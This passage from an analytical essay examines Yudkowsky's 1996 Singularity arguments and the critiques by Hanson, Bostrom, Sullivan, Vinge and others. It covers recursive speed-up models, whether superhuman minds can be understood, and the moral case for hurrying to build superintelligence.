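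He largely backed away from the doubling argument itself. He told Hanson that the passage was an introduction to positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it", and that recursive Moore's law did not describe a plausible situation. He still considered it a minimum case, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in the quality of thought. He believed the Singularity would happen because he thought he could bring it about himself. Given hardware equal to a human brain and a Manhattan Project to assist him, he expected to have a superhuman scientific intelligence running within five years.

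Hanson replied that the passage was by far the most technical argument about timing he had found on Yudkowsky's pages, and that Yudkowsky had to defend it against the criticisms if he wanted people to accept it as a lower bound. That seems right, because a lower bound has to be pessimistic about everything that matters, and this one is pessimistic about the quality of minds but as optimistic as possible about how hard chips are to improve. Yudkowsky declined to produce growth equations, which he said had "never successfully predicted the course of the human race". He wrote that he could fake up a graph from Eurisko's runs and past trends in computing, but that this would not be honest to his readers.

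Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Trendline Argument*, gave "substantial credence" to a different case for something like a singularity. The time the world economy takes to double has fallen in a few distinct steps over history, and another step of similar size would bring it down to about two years within decades. His best explanation was that growth depends on how fast the supply of workers can grow, a limit that uploads or AIs would remove. The economy might then grow about as fast as computer hardware improves, which is far faster than any economy has grown but still exponential.

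### Yudkowsky's restatements of 2008 and 2013

Ten years later Yudkowsky regarded Moore's law as a red herring, but he returned to it in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay from his long debate with Hanson about self-improving AI. The essay begins with a friend who buys a bond for $10,000 and spends the $500 it pays each year. The friend's income rises from $100,000 to $100,500 a year and then stays there. For it to grow exponentially, he would have to keep reinvesting the payments.

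Yudkowsky thought chip engineers with computers on their desks were like the friend with one bond. His test was to change the engineers' computers and see what happened to the pace of research. If Intel's engineers had to work on machines from 1998, he guessed that a doubling would take nineteen months instead of the usual eighteen. If they received sealed machines from 2018, he guessed it would take seventeen. Then he imagined that the engineers were uploads running on the chips they made. Chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast in calendar time.

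This is a substantive answer to Kitchen and Sullivan. If better tools have hardly sped up the engineers, the historical record comes close to describing minds of constant speed, although the number of minds grew. But the answer depends on a guess about Intel, as Yudkowsky admitted. One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky thought a cluster of old machines could do so at an acceptable price, though he was less sure about simulating the physics of new kinds of chip.

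His equation is the 1996 calculation in other symbols. Let y be the total time the researchers have experienced. If their speed grows exponentially with y, then:

dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(T − t), which becomes infinite at the date T, but the method does not require an exponential. Anyone can take the rate of progress they expect from human engineers, treat it as a function of working time, and run the researchers at the resulting speed. If chips would stagnate for ten years in our world, the uploads would also wait ten years by their own clocks, which at 64 times human speed is about eight weeks of calendar time.

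More's experiments also matter to the model, since Yudkowsky had to assume that robot hands and sensors speed up along with the chips. He wrote that if hands and sensors limit research, their rate of progress should go into the equation instead. In the comments, Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and complained that it left out the usual ingredients of even the simplest growth models. He also pointed out that several things can encourage one another in a loop without any acceleration. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off, and that with poor enough returns, feedback produces slower growth than the original process.

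By 2013 Yudkowsky was presenting the size of those returns as an open problem. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he asks how much further improvement a mind gets from investing its improvements in itself. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron led to in the next round of fission. It dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's pile ran at 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, slowly enough for the team to shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons come out late, and without that delay the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second.

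Yudkowsky sorted positions on AI in the same way. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which each improvement takes exponentially more effort than the last and a self-improving program soon levels off. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth gradually, a view he attributed to Hanson. If k is far above 1, there is an explosion. He favoured this last view, partly because of evidence from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so better brains did not seem to require exponentially more natural selection. He called his summary of this argument "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection also works very differently from engineering, so it is hard to know how much this evidence applies to AI.

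### Whether research is getting harder

The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) provided the figures Hanson had asked for in 1998. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, they measured how much research it takes to sustain various kinds of progress. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also estimated that research productivity across the US economy halved about every thirteen years.

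This result confirms that Hanson was right about the direction of the effect, but the effect is too small to stop the runaway in the table above, even though people often cite it against an intelligence explosion. Moore's law went through roughly twenty-one doublings between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, so an eighteenfold increase in research means that each doubling took about 15 per cent more than the one before. The runaway stops only when that increase reaches 100 per cent. At 15 per cent, infinite speed would arrive after about 4.7 years instead of four.

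This rough calculation does not show that the scenario is realistic. It treats adding a researcher as equivalent to speeding one up, and it leaves out the help researchers got from better computers, which was Kitchen's point. It also ignores the time it takes to build factories. Still, diminishing returns in chip-making look much too mild to stop the process without More's bottlenecks.

Another criticism concerns how much the extra computing power achieves. A chart on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, shows computer chess ratings rising in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. The LessWrong post *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom* generalises the pattern, arguing that every significant gain in capability takes a doubling of inputs. For example, a programmer can write a noticeably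 better program in two years than in one, but adding a single day to the first year makes no noticeable difference.

The chess result depends on the scale, though. A player rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. When ratings rise in a straight line, the odds of winning therefore rise exponentially. It is unclear which measure better represents "intelligence", and chess results cannot show which, because playing chess better does not help a program improve its own code.

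The philosopher David Thorstad brought these objections together in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that progress can stall on whichever part of the process is hardest to speed up, that physical limits on chips are close, and that exponential growth in computing has often brought only linear gains in performance. He thinks a claim as strong as sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence needs much better evidence than its defenders have offered. That criticism fits the 1996 essay, which offered hardly any. The bottleneck objection seems the strongest of the four, because it holds even if research never gets harder. The force of the objection about diminishing returns depends on how quickly returns diminish, and the rate for chips supports the hypothesis's defenders.

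### AI research done by AI

By 2025 the discussion had largely moved from chips to software. An AI that finds a better training method can use it without waiting for a new factory, which removes one of More's delays. Economists who study this measure how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, a number usually written as r. If r is above 1, improvements come faster and faster once AI does all the work. An r of exactly 1 corresponds to the third row of the table.

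In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) gave a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 1.8 times as much work as the last, so the gaps between doublings shrink by only about a tenth each time. At the bottom of the range, progress slows down. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. These forecasts are much more modest than infinite speed in four years, though the reasoning is recognisably the same.

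Their answer assumes that researchers can make progress without much more computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to test this with data on AI companies' staff and computing budgets. Extra researchers could make up for scarce computing power in one version of their model, but not in another that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. So the data did not settle More's question about waiting for results. That delay also depends partly on skill, since a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them.

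Even when AI does a large share of the research, the speed-up may be modest. If a project consisted of tasks done one after another, and AI finished 26 per cent of them instantly, the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times as fast, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its scenario *AI 2027* (2025) on the feedback loop Yudkowsky described in 1996, but with improvements to training methods instead of chips. In the scenario, a fictional company uses AI systems to automate first its coding and then its AI research, and superintelligence arrives in late 2027. But an early speed-up would not show how quickly further improvements will get harder to find.

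The researcher Ege Erdil argues for longer timelines, partly because he thinks progress in AI depends on growing amounts of computing power as well as on ideas. On this view, AI researchers who think very fast would still have to wait for the computers they need for experiments, which is More's objection applied to software.

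## The claim that smarter minds cannot be understood

Even if the doubling argument worked, it would only show that the Singularity would produce minds that think very fast. Yudkowsky also wanted to persuade readers that these minds would be better in a way that speed cannot produce, and that people therefore could not understand them.

The standard illustration was Vinge's sped-up dog, which never reaches a human insight because extra time only helps with thoughts it could already have had. Max More added that a fast dog still cannot play chess, solve differential equations or read one of Vinge's novels. But he used the dog to argue for caution. He reasoned that running a human-level AI faster would not produce a superior one, just as running a dog's mind faster does not produce a human one, so somebody would still have to work out how to build a superior AI.

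The dog example also shows only that there is a step between dogs and people, and there may be no further step above people. In December 1996 a list member who signed as Twirlip argued that Yudkowsky could not assume that a "damage gradient", presumably from injured brains to healthy ones, would keep rising, because it might level off "at some universal point". Yudkowsky answered in *Re: Singularity-worship* by quoting his essay's account of what being smarter consists of.

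### Smartness and the Perceptual Transcend

The essay defines "smartness" informally, as the measure of what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. The four fit into a small table:

| | At once | With work |
|---|---|---|
| Finds unaided | Obvious | Inventable |
| Grasps once shown | Obvious in retrospect | Comprehensible |

The answer to a good riddle is obvious in retrospect, and a student may understand a long proof that they could never have invented. Yudkowsky compared the difference between coming up with an idea and understanding it afterward to the difference between P and NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose answers it can check quickly. For example, filling in a hard sudoku takes much longer than checking a finished one.

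"Staring into the Singularity" explains the columns in terms of semantic primitives, the ideas that a mind handles as single units. People have to work to assemble these primitives into larger structures. A Perceptual Transcend occurs when the structures of one generation "become the semantic primitives of the next". Everything that had been comprehensible becomes obvious in retrospect, and everything that had been inventable becomes obvious, so the contents of the table's right-hand column move to the left.

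An example from mathematics gives some idea of the experience. Adding the odd numbers in order from 1 always gives a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A student can prove this with algebra, since n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)² means that adding the next odd number to one square always gives the next square. The student can check each line and still not feel why the result is true. Suppose the student then draws a single dot and puts three more around two of its sides in an L shape, making a two-by-two square. An L of five more dots makes it three by three, and an L of seven makes it four by four. The student now sees the whole proof at a glance and can use it as a single idea when thinking about something else.

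After a Perceptual Transcend, a mind would see a hundred-page proof in this way. Yudkowsky thought such a mind would be fairly easy to engineer with enough computing power, since a computer could turn any finished structure into a new primitive. He called it an open question whether the mind would then invent new kinds of structure, but it could at least build the old kinds out of much larger pieces. In the worst case, he wrote, all progress would become automatic and involve no conscious creativity, but people could "always go back to being mortal".

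By this definition, the new mind is enormously more capable than a person but not necessarily incomprehensible. Everything a Perceptual Transcend moves into the left-hand column was previously in the right-hand column, so people could already understand it with enough work. Only what the mind builds afterwards might be beyond their understanding.

### Whether a mind that can simulate anything can understand anything

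Damien Sullivan addressed this gap with a picture from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which a square contains all truths and a branching tree inside it represents those that can be reached by proof. Sullivan argued that a newborn Power that finds every branch humanity has explored obvious is still inside the square. It will explore the next few layers of branches faster than people could, but a person with enough time and interest might well be able to follow it. Sullivan suggested that people find the number line obvious because they have a row of neurons laid out like one, and that a Power might be born with the same easy grasp of transfinite numbers, which mathematicians use to compare infinite quantities. He found this "rather philosophically unprofound", because people had worked out transfinite numbers without an inborn grasp of them.

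Sullivan's positive argument came from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one such machine can imitate any other if given its table. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same. So if a superintelligence is a computer of any ordinary kind, a person could in principle carry out every step of its thinking. Sullivan concluded that all undamaged humans and other thinking beings "share the same area of comprehensibility". On this view, the difference between a Power and a person is like that between a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and one with four kilobytes. A difference in kind would be like that between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence of anything that far above us.

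Yudkowsky had called this kind of argument "practically irrelevant" in 1996, because people could only simulate a Power's thoughts "through billions of years of labor". Figures from his later *Singularity Analysis* suggest that he was not exaggerating. He estimates that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that neurons work at about 200 cycles a second. If every synapse takes one written step per cycle, a person who writes one step a second would need about 600 million years to simulate one second of ordinary human thought. Yudkowsky also wrote that he could work through all of somebody's neurons by hand and probably never glimpse what the person was thinking, just as a trained dog could push the symbols around without knowing what they meant.

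That seems a good answer to anyone who hopes to keep up with a superintelligence in practice, but Sullivan did not hope for this. He allowed for a "practical singularity" in which beings that think a thousand times faster than people overwhelm them.

In 1998 Yudkowsky went further and called Sullivan's thesis "flat wrong" as mathematics. He asked readers to consider a process that no Turing machine with fewer than a quintillion (10¹⁸) states can reproduce. The brain has one ten-thousandth as many synapses, so it could follow small parts of the process but never represent its whole behaviour. The example proves that some processes are too big for a human brain to represent. But Sullivan had already said that there might be ideas "we don't have the memory to hold the parts of", and had counted this as a difference of degree. Yudkowsky also doubted that the real Singularity would involve anything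 so large.

Yudkowsky's better argument concerns density. Programmers shorten code by finding whatever repeats and writing it only once, and the more thoroughly they do this, the harder the code is to read. He expected a sufficiently smart mind to write short programs in which everything affects everything else. A person might be able to memorise such a program and still not see why it works, perhaps even if it had only a few dozen parts. This would also answer Hanson's point that groups of people already understand and manage systems too complicated for any one of them. Groups do this by dividing the system up, which is much harder if no part makes sense without the rest. But Yudkowsky had no estimate of how much density people can handle, and no example of a short program that nobody who studied it could understand.

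### Insects, goldfish and language

Most of the list argued over comparisons with animals instead. Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people, and others preferred insects. The programmer Hal Finney examined the insect comparison in September 1998. He wrote that insects probably do not understand anything, so it means little to say that they do not understand us. But their instincts contain a model of the world, he argued, and one can ask how well that model works when they encounter a human.

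Finney found that it works reasonably well. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is sensible because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive by living with humans. None of these insects knows anything about human society, but they predict the parts of human behaviour that matter to them. He suggested that people might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about superhuman minds whose inner life they could not understand.

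The comparison is less comforting than it looks. The insects that live alongside people today do so because natural selection killed the ones that dealt with humans badly, over very many generations, not because insects worked out what to do. People meeting the first superintelligence would have no such history to draw on. And all a flea achieves is survival in a world that humans run for their own purposes, which is much less than most Extropians were hoping for.

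Hanson saw no reason to accept the assumption behind both comparisons, that minds form a single ranking in which each is baffled by anything much higher up. He thought a creature's ability to understand smarter minds depends on whether it can think in abstractions at all and how much it knows about minds in general. Theories of language, logic and computation draw a sharp line between general systems, which can express almost any claim, and narrow ones, which cannot. Humans, unlike goldfish, crossed that line when they acquired language. Hanson wrote that even some "really stupid" computer programs could take in nearly anything if somebody explained it in enough detail. He also pointed out that people had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought.

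This is probably the most persuasive objection on the list's side, because it explains why the goldfish fails and why that explanation does not apply to people. Its weak point is the phrase "in enough detail". A person may understand each sentence of an explanation that takes ten thousand years to read, and Yudkowsky's arguments about time and density apply to such cases. Hanson's more modest claim, that people can grasp the general nature of minds much more capable than their own, is easier to defend.

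Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition was still that superhumans would be unknowable, but he said a more level-headed view had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He imagined a superhuman mind whose conscious part was not much deeper than a human's. Beneath it, a vast number of unconscious processes would sort and connect information and pass up the results. This mind would be "a lot like a human, but with extraordinarily good 'intuition'", and he thought people could picture it fairly well because most of what goes on in their own heads is unconscious too. Hanson said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he noted that Vinge still liked to use the word.

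Vinge still held this view in 2008, when he said in an interview that he was more strongly convinced than most people that nobody could see past the singularity. He compared this to a goldfish being unable to understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. Orban published the interview in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*.

The same intuition lay behind Vinge's answer to Michael Lorrey's proposal of a receding horizon. Sullivan had made a related point. He saw no reason why the people causing the change should lose track of it, since they would be learning all the time. In the message that Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge objected that "horizon" recalls earlier technological changes, which the human mind was flexible enough to absorb. He doubted that the same person would still be there afterwards because he had been thinking about computer systems spread over many machines,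 in which processes constantly start, merge and split. If some of those processes had at least human intelligence, it would be hard to say which of them was the person who had set out towards the horizon.

His own example of such a world is surprisingly easy to follow. In a 1996 essay, which he attached to his replies as one "possible flavor of unknowability", he described a network of billions of nodes whose selves keep changing size. They compete in the way that bacteria trade genes or companies take one another over, and the winners keep the losers' knowledge. A reader couldn't predict from this what a given node would think on a given day, but would still learn quite a lot about the world, including that losing there need not mean dying.

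### Prediction without understanding

People often predict things they cannot follow in detail. Nobody can track the molecules of air in a tyre, but any mechanic can predict that adding air will raise the pressure. So even a mind that people could never understand might behave in ways they could foresee.

The quantum theorist Michael Nielsen thought that much of the talk about unpredictability confused prediction with certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good reason to think it very likely. Predicting means giving some futures a higher probability than others, and Nielsen found it "ridiculous" to say that nobody could do this for a world with superintelligence.

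Nielsen started with physical limits. If Einstein's theory of relativity is right, a signal that travelled faster than light could also be sent into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no mind, however intelligent, will send one. Physicists can also discover new limits from known physics. In 1982 two groups used only facts available since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Vinge had once suggested that a superhuman civilisation could achieve any goal that people could state and measure, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear exceptions. Such limits leave open whether people will survive, and Nielsen conceded in turn that they are "arguably not so interesting". He was also not sure how much anyone could say about future politics and economics.

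Hanson had argued about the harder kind of prediction in July 1998 with Dan Clemmensen, another list member. Clemmensen held that nobody could assign a probability to any physically possible action a superintelligence might choose. Hanson answered in *Re: The Singularity* that Clemmensen probably could not think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, though other people could. Clemmensen replied that for black holes he could look up the answer or ask an expert. When Hanson offered his own paper as an example of mathematical prediction about life after the Singularity, Clemmensen praised the reasoning but objected that it began from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about what the superintelligence would be like and what it would want.

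Clemmensen was right that the prediction depended on the assumptions. That is a reason to find out which assumptions are true, though it doesn't settle whether anyone can. Bostrom thought people could, at least in part, because they would be building the superintelligence. He imagined the future as a set of tracks, each leading to the state of the world that some set of values rates highest. Once on a track, events would stay on it. Most of the tracks worth considering would correspond to values that influential people were likely to hold when the first superintelligence was built. Posthumans might still be as strange to us as we are to goldfish in one respect, since nobody today could imagine what their happiness felt like, but Bostrom thought people could still predict a good deal of what they would do.

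Yudkowsky answered this sort of forecast with what he called the simplicity barrier. He argued that people picture the future by altering the present, but a superintelligence could start again from nothing. Most of what people take for granted rests on evolution, on everyday physics or on game theory, the mathematics of dealing with rivals and partners, and he expected all of these foundations to disappear. His test was whether a forecaster could explain a prediction to an AI that began as a blank slate. For instance, a forecast of competition among superintelligences assumes that there will be more than one of them, that their goals will conflict and that resources will be limited, and he doubted all three assumptions.

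This discipline is useful, and it would have ruled out many of the predictions on the list. But a world without evolution and rivalry would be unfamiliar rather than incomprehensible, and it might even be simpler to describe than the present one. Yudkowsky came close to saying so. He wrote that he "might even bet" that the behaviour people could observe from outside would follow a few simple rules, because the basic questions about humanity's fate seemed to have yes-or-no answers. His three questions were whether the new minds would need anybody's atoms, whether they would value humans, and whether they would upgrade people by force. He had no idea what the answers were. Even so, this was far from the "utter incomprehensibility" he had announced in 1996, though in 1998 he still listed "unknowability" as part of what he meant by the Singularity.

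### Steering, and the case for speed

Bostrom objected that if a superintelligence were completely unpredictable, nobody would have a reason to try to steer the outcome. This applies to when it is built as much as to how it is designed. Suppose that a superintelligence is as likely to produce a very good world as an equally bad one, and that nothing people do can change those odds. The expected value of the outcome is then zero, so reaching it twenty years earlier gains nothing. Someone who was sure that humanity would otherwise die out might still take the gamble, but they would be relying on a prediction about the future without superintelligence.

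To argue that sooner is better, an advocate of speed has to treat a good outcome as more likely than a bad one, and any reason for doing so is a prediction about how superintelligent minds will behave. Yudkowsky made such a prediction in the same message in which he described Powers as "incomprehensible from any human standpoint", assuring Twirlip near the end that "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off".

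People may be able to predict the outcome of a smarter mind's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. A beginner playing chess against Garry Kasparov cannot predict Kasparov's moves, or the beginner would play as well as he does. But the beginner can predict that Kasparov will win, because he knows Kasparov is trying to win. The essay's argument for speed therefore requires people to know at least what smarter minds will want, even though those minds are supposed to be beyond their understanding.

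If people can know that much about a smarter mind, they may be able to learn more, and perhaps to influence it. Vinge thought that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death" to speculate about what superhumans would be like. Extra time would then be useful in a way it would not be under complete ignorance. If ten more years of work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 60 per cent, an advocate of speed has to show that the harm from the delay would outweigh the benefit of those ten points.

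## The moral argument: build a smarter mind and let it find the meaning of life

Yudkowsky trusted minds he called incomprehensible because he thought morality has right answers, much as arithmetic does. A sufficiently intelligent mind would find them and act on them, so people did not need to know the answers before they built one. He set out this argument in *Re: Singularity-worship* on 3 December 1996, about two weeks after he announced the essay, and returned to it in his comment for Hanson's 1998 collection. Pieced together from the two, it runs:

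1. People pursue most of their goals for the sake of other goals, so a goal needs a justification.
2. There may be a final goal that justifies itself and holds for everyone, whatever they happen to want. This would be the meaning of life.
3. No human has found it.
4. Smarter minds are more likely to find it, and more likely to act on it once they have.
5. If there is no such goal, then nothing matters, and people lose nothing by having looked for it.
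6. The best goal for the time being is therefore to create smarter minds.

The conclusion is the same as the Interim Meaning of Life that Yudkowsky had announced in November, except that the announcement added "as fast as possible". The six steps argue for wanting the Singularity, but none of them gives a reason to hurry. In December 1998, in a thread titled *Re: Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, he told Bostrom that he did not morally care when the Singularity happened, as long as it was within the next thousand years or so. He wanted to hurry because he thought humanity was likely to wipe itself out if it waited.

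### A goal that justifies itself

Yudkowsky's example of an ordinary goal was crossing a room to get a tissue. A person does this to blow their nose, and blows their nose to stop an itch. If a tissue is already within reach, the reason for crossing the room disappears, so it is useful to have a mind that checks its reasons. But the chain of reasons soon ends at the itch, which is unpleasant because evolution made it so. Yudkowsky thought nearly all human goals end in something that evolution or upbringing supplied. He did not count these as proper endings because they were "simply manufactured without any justification whatsoever".

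Yudkowsky wanted a final goal that supports itself, and compared it to the First Cause, the supposed origin of everything that needs no earlier cause. A First Cause would not depend on anything else, including the observer, and he expected the same of a final goal. Twirlip had asked him why the meaning of life should be the same for all observers. To Twirlip, the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him. Yudkowsky replied that even if the final goal were something as private as pleasure, its justification would still apply to everybody, just as a correct explanation of consciousness would have to apply to all minds.

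This makes it plausible that a self-justifying goal would be universal if one existed, but it gives no reason to think one does. A First Cause would at least explain why the world exists, whereas there is no comparable fact that only a final goal could explain. Yudkowsky noticed this difference. In *Re: Boredom*, a February 1997 post, he wrote of "engineering" a self-justifying goal instead of discovering one, because he could point to the universe and to conscious experience but to nothing similar in ethics. He thought the job would require solving both the First Cause and the problem of why there is any conscious experience, and he put the probability of success at between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on how optimistic he felt that day. It is also odd to treat an engineered goal as independent of what anybody wants, since its builders would first have to want to build it.

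The argument also has a logical gap. A chain of justifications can go on forever, circle back on itself, or stop. Even if every chain stops, it does not follow that they all stop at the same place, just as everyone's having a mother does not mean that one woman is everyone's mother. One person's reasons may end in pleasure, another's in friendship or in understanding the world. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky allowed that there might be more than one ultimate good, but he rated the scenario in which superintelligences split over them as only "very slightly plausible".

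Yudkowsky distrusted the goals people already have, which may be partly why he was reluctant to accept several final goals. Yudkowsky (1998) told Paul Hughes, another list member, that human emotions were a legacy from hunter-gatherer tribes and served evolution's purposes. He said that a person who put survival first was "just embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". He believed that the goals people reach by thinking correspond to something real, just as what they see usually does, and that choosing the wrong goal was like hallucinating.

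Evolution also gave people their eyesight, though, and that doesn't make what they see an illusion. In a post of 4 December 1998, Bostrom accepted that the human wish to survive might be an arbitrary result of evolution but did not see why this mattered. He pointed out that "moral" and "good" are words in a human language, so it is no surprise if their meaning has something to do with human concerns. Yudkowsky replied by rewriting Bostrom's paragraph as a defence of the flat Earth, replacing "moral" and "good" with "real" and "true". The reply is clever, but people found out that the Earth was round by checking their opinions against the Earth, and the two men were arguing about whether there is anything to check moral opinions against.

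### How much people already know

Bostrom mainly objected to the claim that nobody knows what morality requires. He agreed that people don't know the moral facts in detail or with certainty, but he thought everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and could write down many similar truths. Some of these truths are relevant to the Singularity. If it is good for people now alive to have the chance to become superintelligent, that should count in deciding how hard to push for the Singularity. If postponing it by one year would dramatically improve everyone's chance of surviving it, Bostrom felt "pretty sure" that waiting would be right.

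Yudkowsky was at least 90 per cent sure that torture was not right, and would "cheerfully shoot such a torturer", but he would not say he knew it was wrong. He said that anyone short of superintelligence had to respect the rules of social cooperation, and that for him the ends could not justify the means. But he would not hold himself responsible for what an ethical superintelligence did, even if he had built it and correctly predicted its actions.

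He didn't accept Bostrom's point about survival either. He wrote that if letting present people survive was the moral thing to do, the same reasoning would bind the superintelligences, and they would do it. If the reasoning was mistaken, it would not bind them, and nobody should want it to. Bostrom's list of known truths can't rebut this answer, because a smarter mind would also know every truth on the list. But the answer depends entirely on the smarter mind caring about those truths.

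### Whether a mind that knows the good will pursue it

Bostrom thought the argument failed here. Some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he saw no level of intelligence above which wickedness becomes impossible. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise good and bad, but he called it "a different question" whether such a mind would want to act on what it recognised. Yudkowsky (1998) quoted the passage in his reply of 6 December.

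Philosophers disagree about whether the two can come apart. Internalists hold that sincerely judging an act to be right includes being moved, at least a little, to do it. Externalists hold that the judgement and the motive are separate. Their usual example is a person so depressed that he knows he ought to help a friend and feels no pull to do it. An internalist can reply that he no longer really makes the judgement, or that the pull is there but too faint to notice. Neither reply helps Yudkowsky much. He needed the pull to win every time, in minds built nothing like human ones. (Confusingly, he called his own belief in objective moral answers "Externalism".)

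Yudkowsky's argument for this was about stability. A seed AI rewrites itself repeatedly, and he asked what would happen to its goals if some rested on reasons and others were arbitrary. The reasoned goals would fit with the rest of what the mind knew, and it could work them out again after each change, but an arbitrary goal lost at any stage would not come back. He gave an 85 per cent chance that there was some point beyond which the reasoned goals were certain to prevail, and thought it nearly certain that they would prevail either way. He thought people who expected their future selves to go on enjoying chocolate were engaging in wishful thinking.

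Dan Fabulich, another member of the list, doubted that a mind could leave its starting point behind in this way. In the December thread, he drew on Hofstadter's discussion of "jumping out of the system" and argued that a mind that adopts rules for breaking its rules is still following rules, and judges the new ones by the standards it already has. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at pursuing its own interests, in the broad sense in which Mother Teresa pursued hers, and Fabulich asked why it would do anything else.

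The stability argument also leaves out a mind's reasons for preserving its goals. While a belief survives self-revision if the evidence keeps supporting it, a goal can survive because the mind deliberately copies it into its next version.

### Whether nothing is lost

The fifth step resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should live as if God exists because the believer stands to gain everything and lose little. In an exchange with Alejandro Dubrovsky, Yudkowsky assumed that moral questions have real answers, independent of anybody's opinion. He reasoned that if they did not, he could do whatever he wanted, which was to act as though they did, and there would be "no true reason why I am wrong". Superintelligences might conclude that all goals have zero value, in which case he expected them to stop. In *Singularity Analysis* he gave this a moderate probability but did not let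 it affect his plans, because it "cancels out" when comparing one use of effort with another. In February 1997 he had written more bluntly that if everything turned out to be meaningless, people could "commit suicide at leisure". He did find it depressing that this might explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, if each one reached its Singularity and then killed itself.

Dubrovsky objected that morality might have real answers that differ from person to person. There would then be no universal goal, but someone could still be in the wrong. Yudkowsky conceded this, though he did not think any such scenario was a strong argument against the Singularity. Fabulich added that many people find their lives meaningful without looking for a universal purpose.

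Bostrom stated the wager most clearly in *Re: FAQ Additions*, in February 1999, and raised two objections to it. If there are no objective values, every action has an expected value of zero, so people should try to find out whether there are any and what they are, since they might gain something and have nothing to lose. His first objection was that this argument already requires some knowledge of objective values. For all that a completely ignorant person knows, sending someone to look for them might be the worst thing anyone could do. Yudkowsky was making a moral claim of his own, without a superintelligence's help, when he told Dubrovsky that it was "unqualifiedly good" for a superintelligence to find out the truth about value and act on it.

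The second objection was that rational people act on the preferences they actually have. Someone who would rather play computer games than search for objective values is not irrational to do so. This objection affects the central step of the wager, because the zeros cancel only for a person who cares about nothing except objective value. Parents who want their children to grow up would still want it if they learned that it had no objective value. Yudkowsky had told Hughes that "if there aren't real answers, then mine are as good as anyone's", but by that reasoning the parents' answers are as good as his.

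Some invented numbers show how much depends on whether an objective good moves all minds. Let 100 stand for the best possible future and 0 for extinction. Suppose that waiting some years to learn how to give an AI good values carries a 10 per cent risk that humanity destroys itself in the meantime. If an objective good moves all minds, any superintelligence will do the right thing, so waiting only adds that risk and lowers the expected value from 100 to 90. If it does not, the outcome depends on the values the builders give the AI. Suppose they have a 20 per cent chance of getting these right if they hurry and a 50 per cent chance if they wait. If wrong values count as 0, hurrying is worth 20 and waiting is worth 45, which is 90 per cent of 50.

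| Hypothesis | Hurry | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| An objective good that moves all minds | 100 | 90 |
| An objective good that does not move all minds | 20 | 45 |
| No objective good, counting only objective value | 0 | 0 |
| No objective good, counting what people want | 20 | 45 |

Suppose someone gives the three hypotheses probabilities of 60, 10 and 30 per cent. If only objective value counts, hurrying is worth 62 and waiting 58.5, so Yudkowsky's conclusion follows. If this person also wants to live, whether or not living has objective value, hurrying is worth 68 and waiting 72, so waiting is better even though the probabilities are the same.

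With these figures, anyone who values their own life should hurry only if they are more than about 71 per cent sure that there is an objective good and that it moves all minds. Yudkowsky was nearly certain that logical goals would win out in a superintelligence, but even at his most optimistic he gave only a 70 per cent chance that a self-justifying goal exists. His own estimates would therefore fall just short of the threshold for hurrying.

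If the risk of self-destruction while waiting were instead 50 per cent, hurrying would be better for anyone who gave the first hypothesis more than about a 9 per cent chance. If extra time taught the builders nothing about giving an AI good values, waiting would never be better. The choice therefore depends heavily on how dangerous waiting is, and Yudkowsky thought it very dangerous, mainly because of nanotechnology.

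### "Never lie to an AI"

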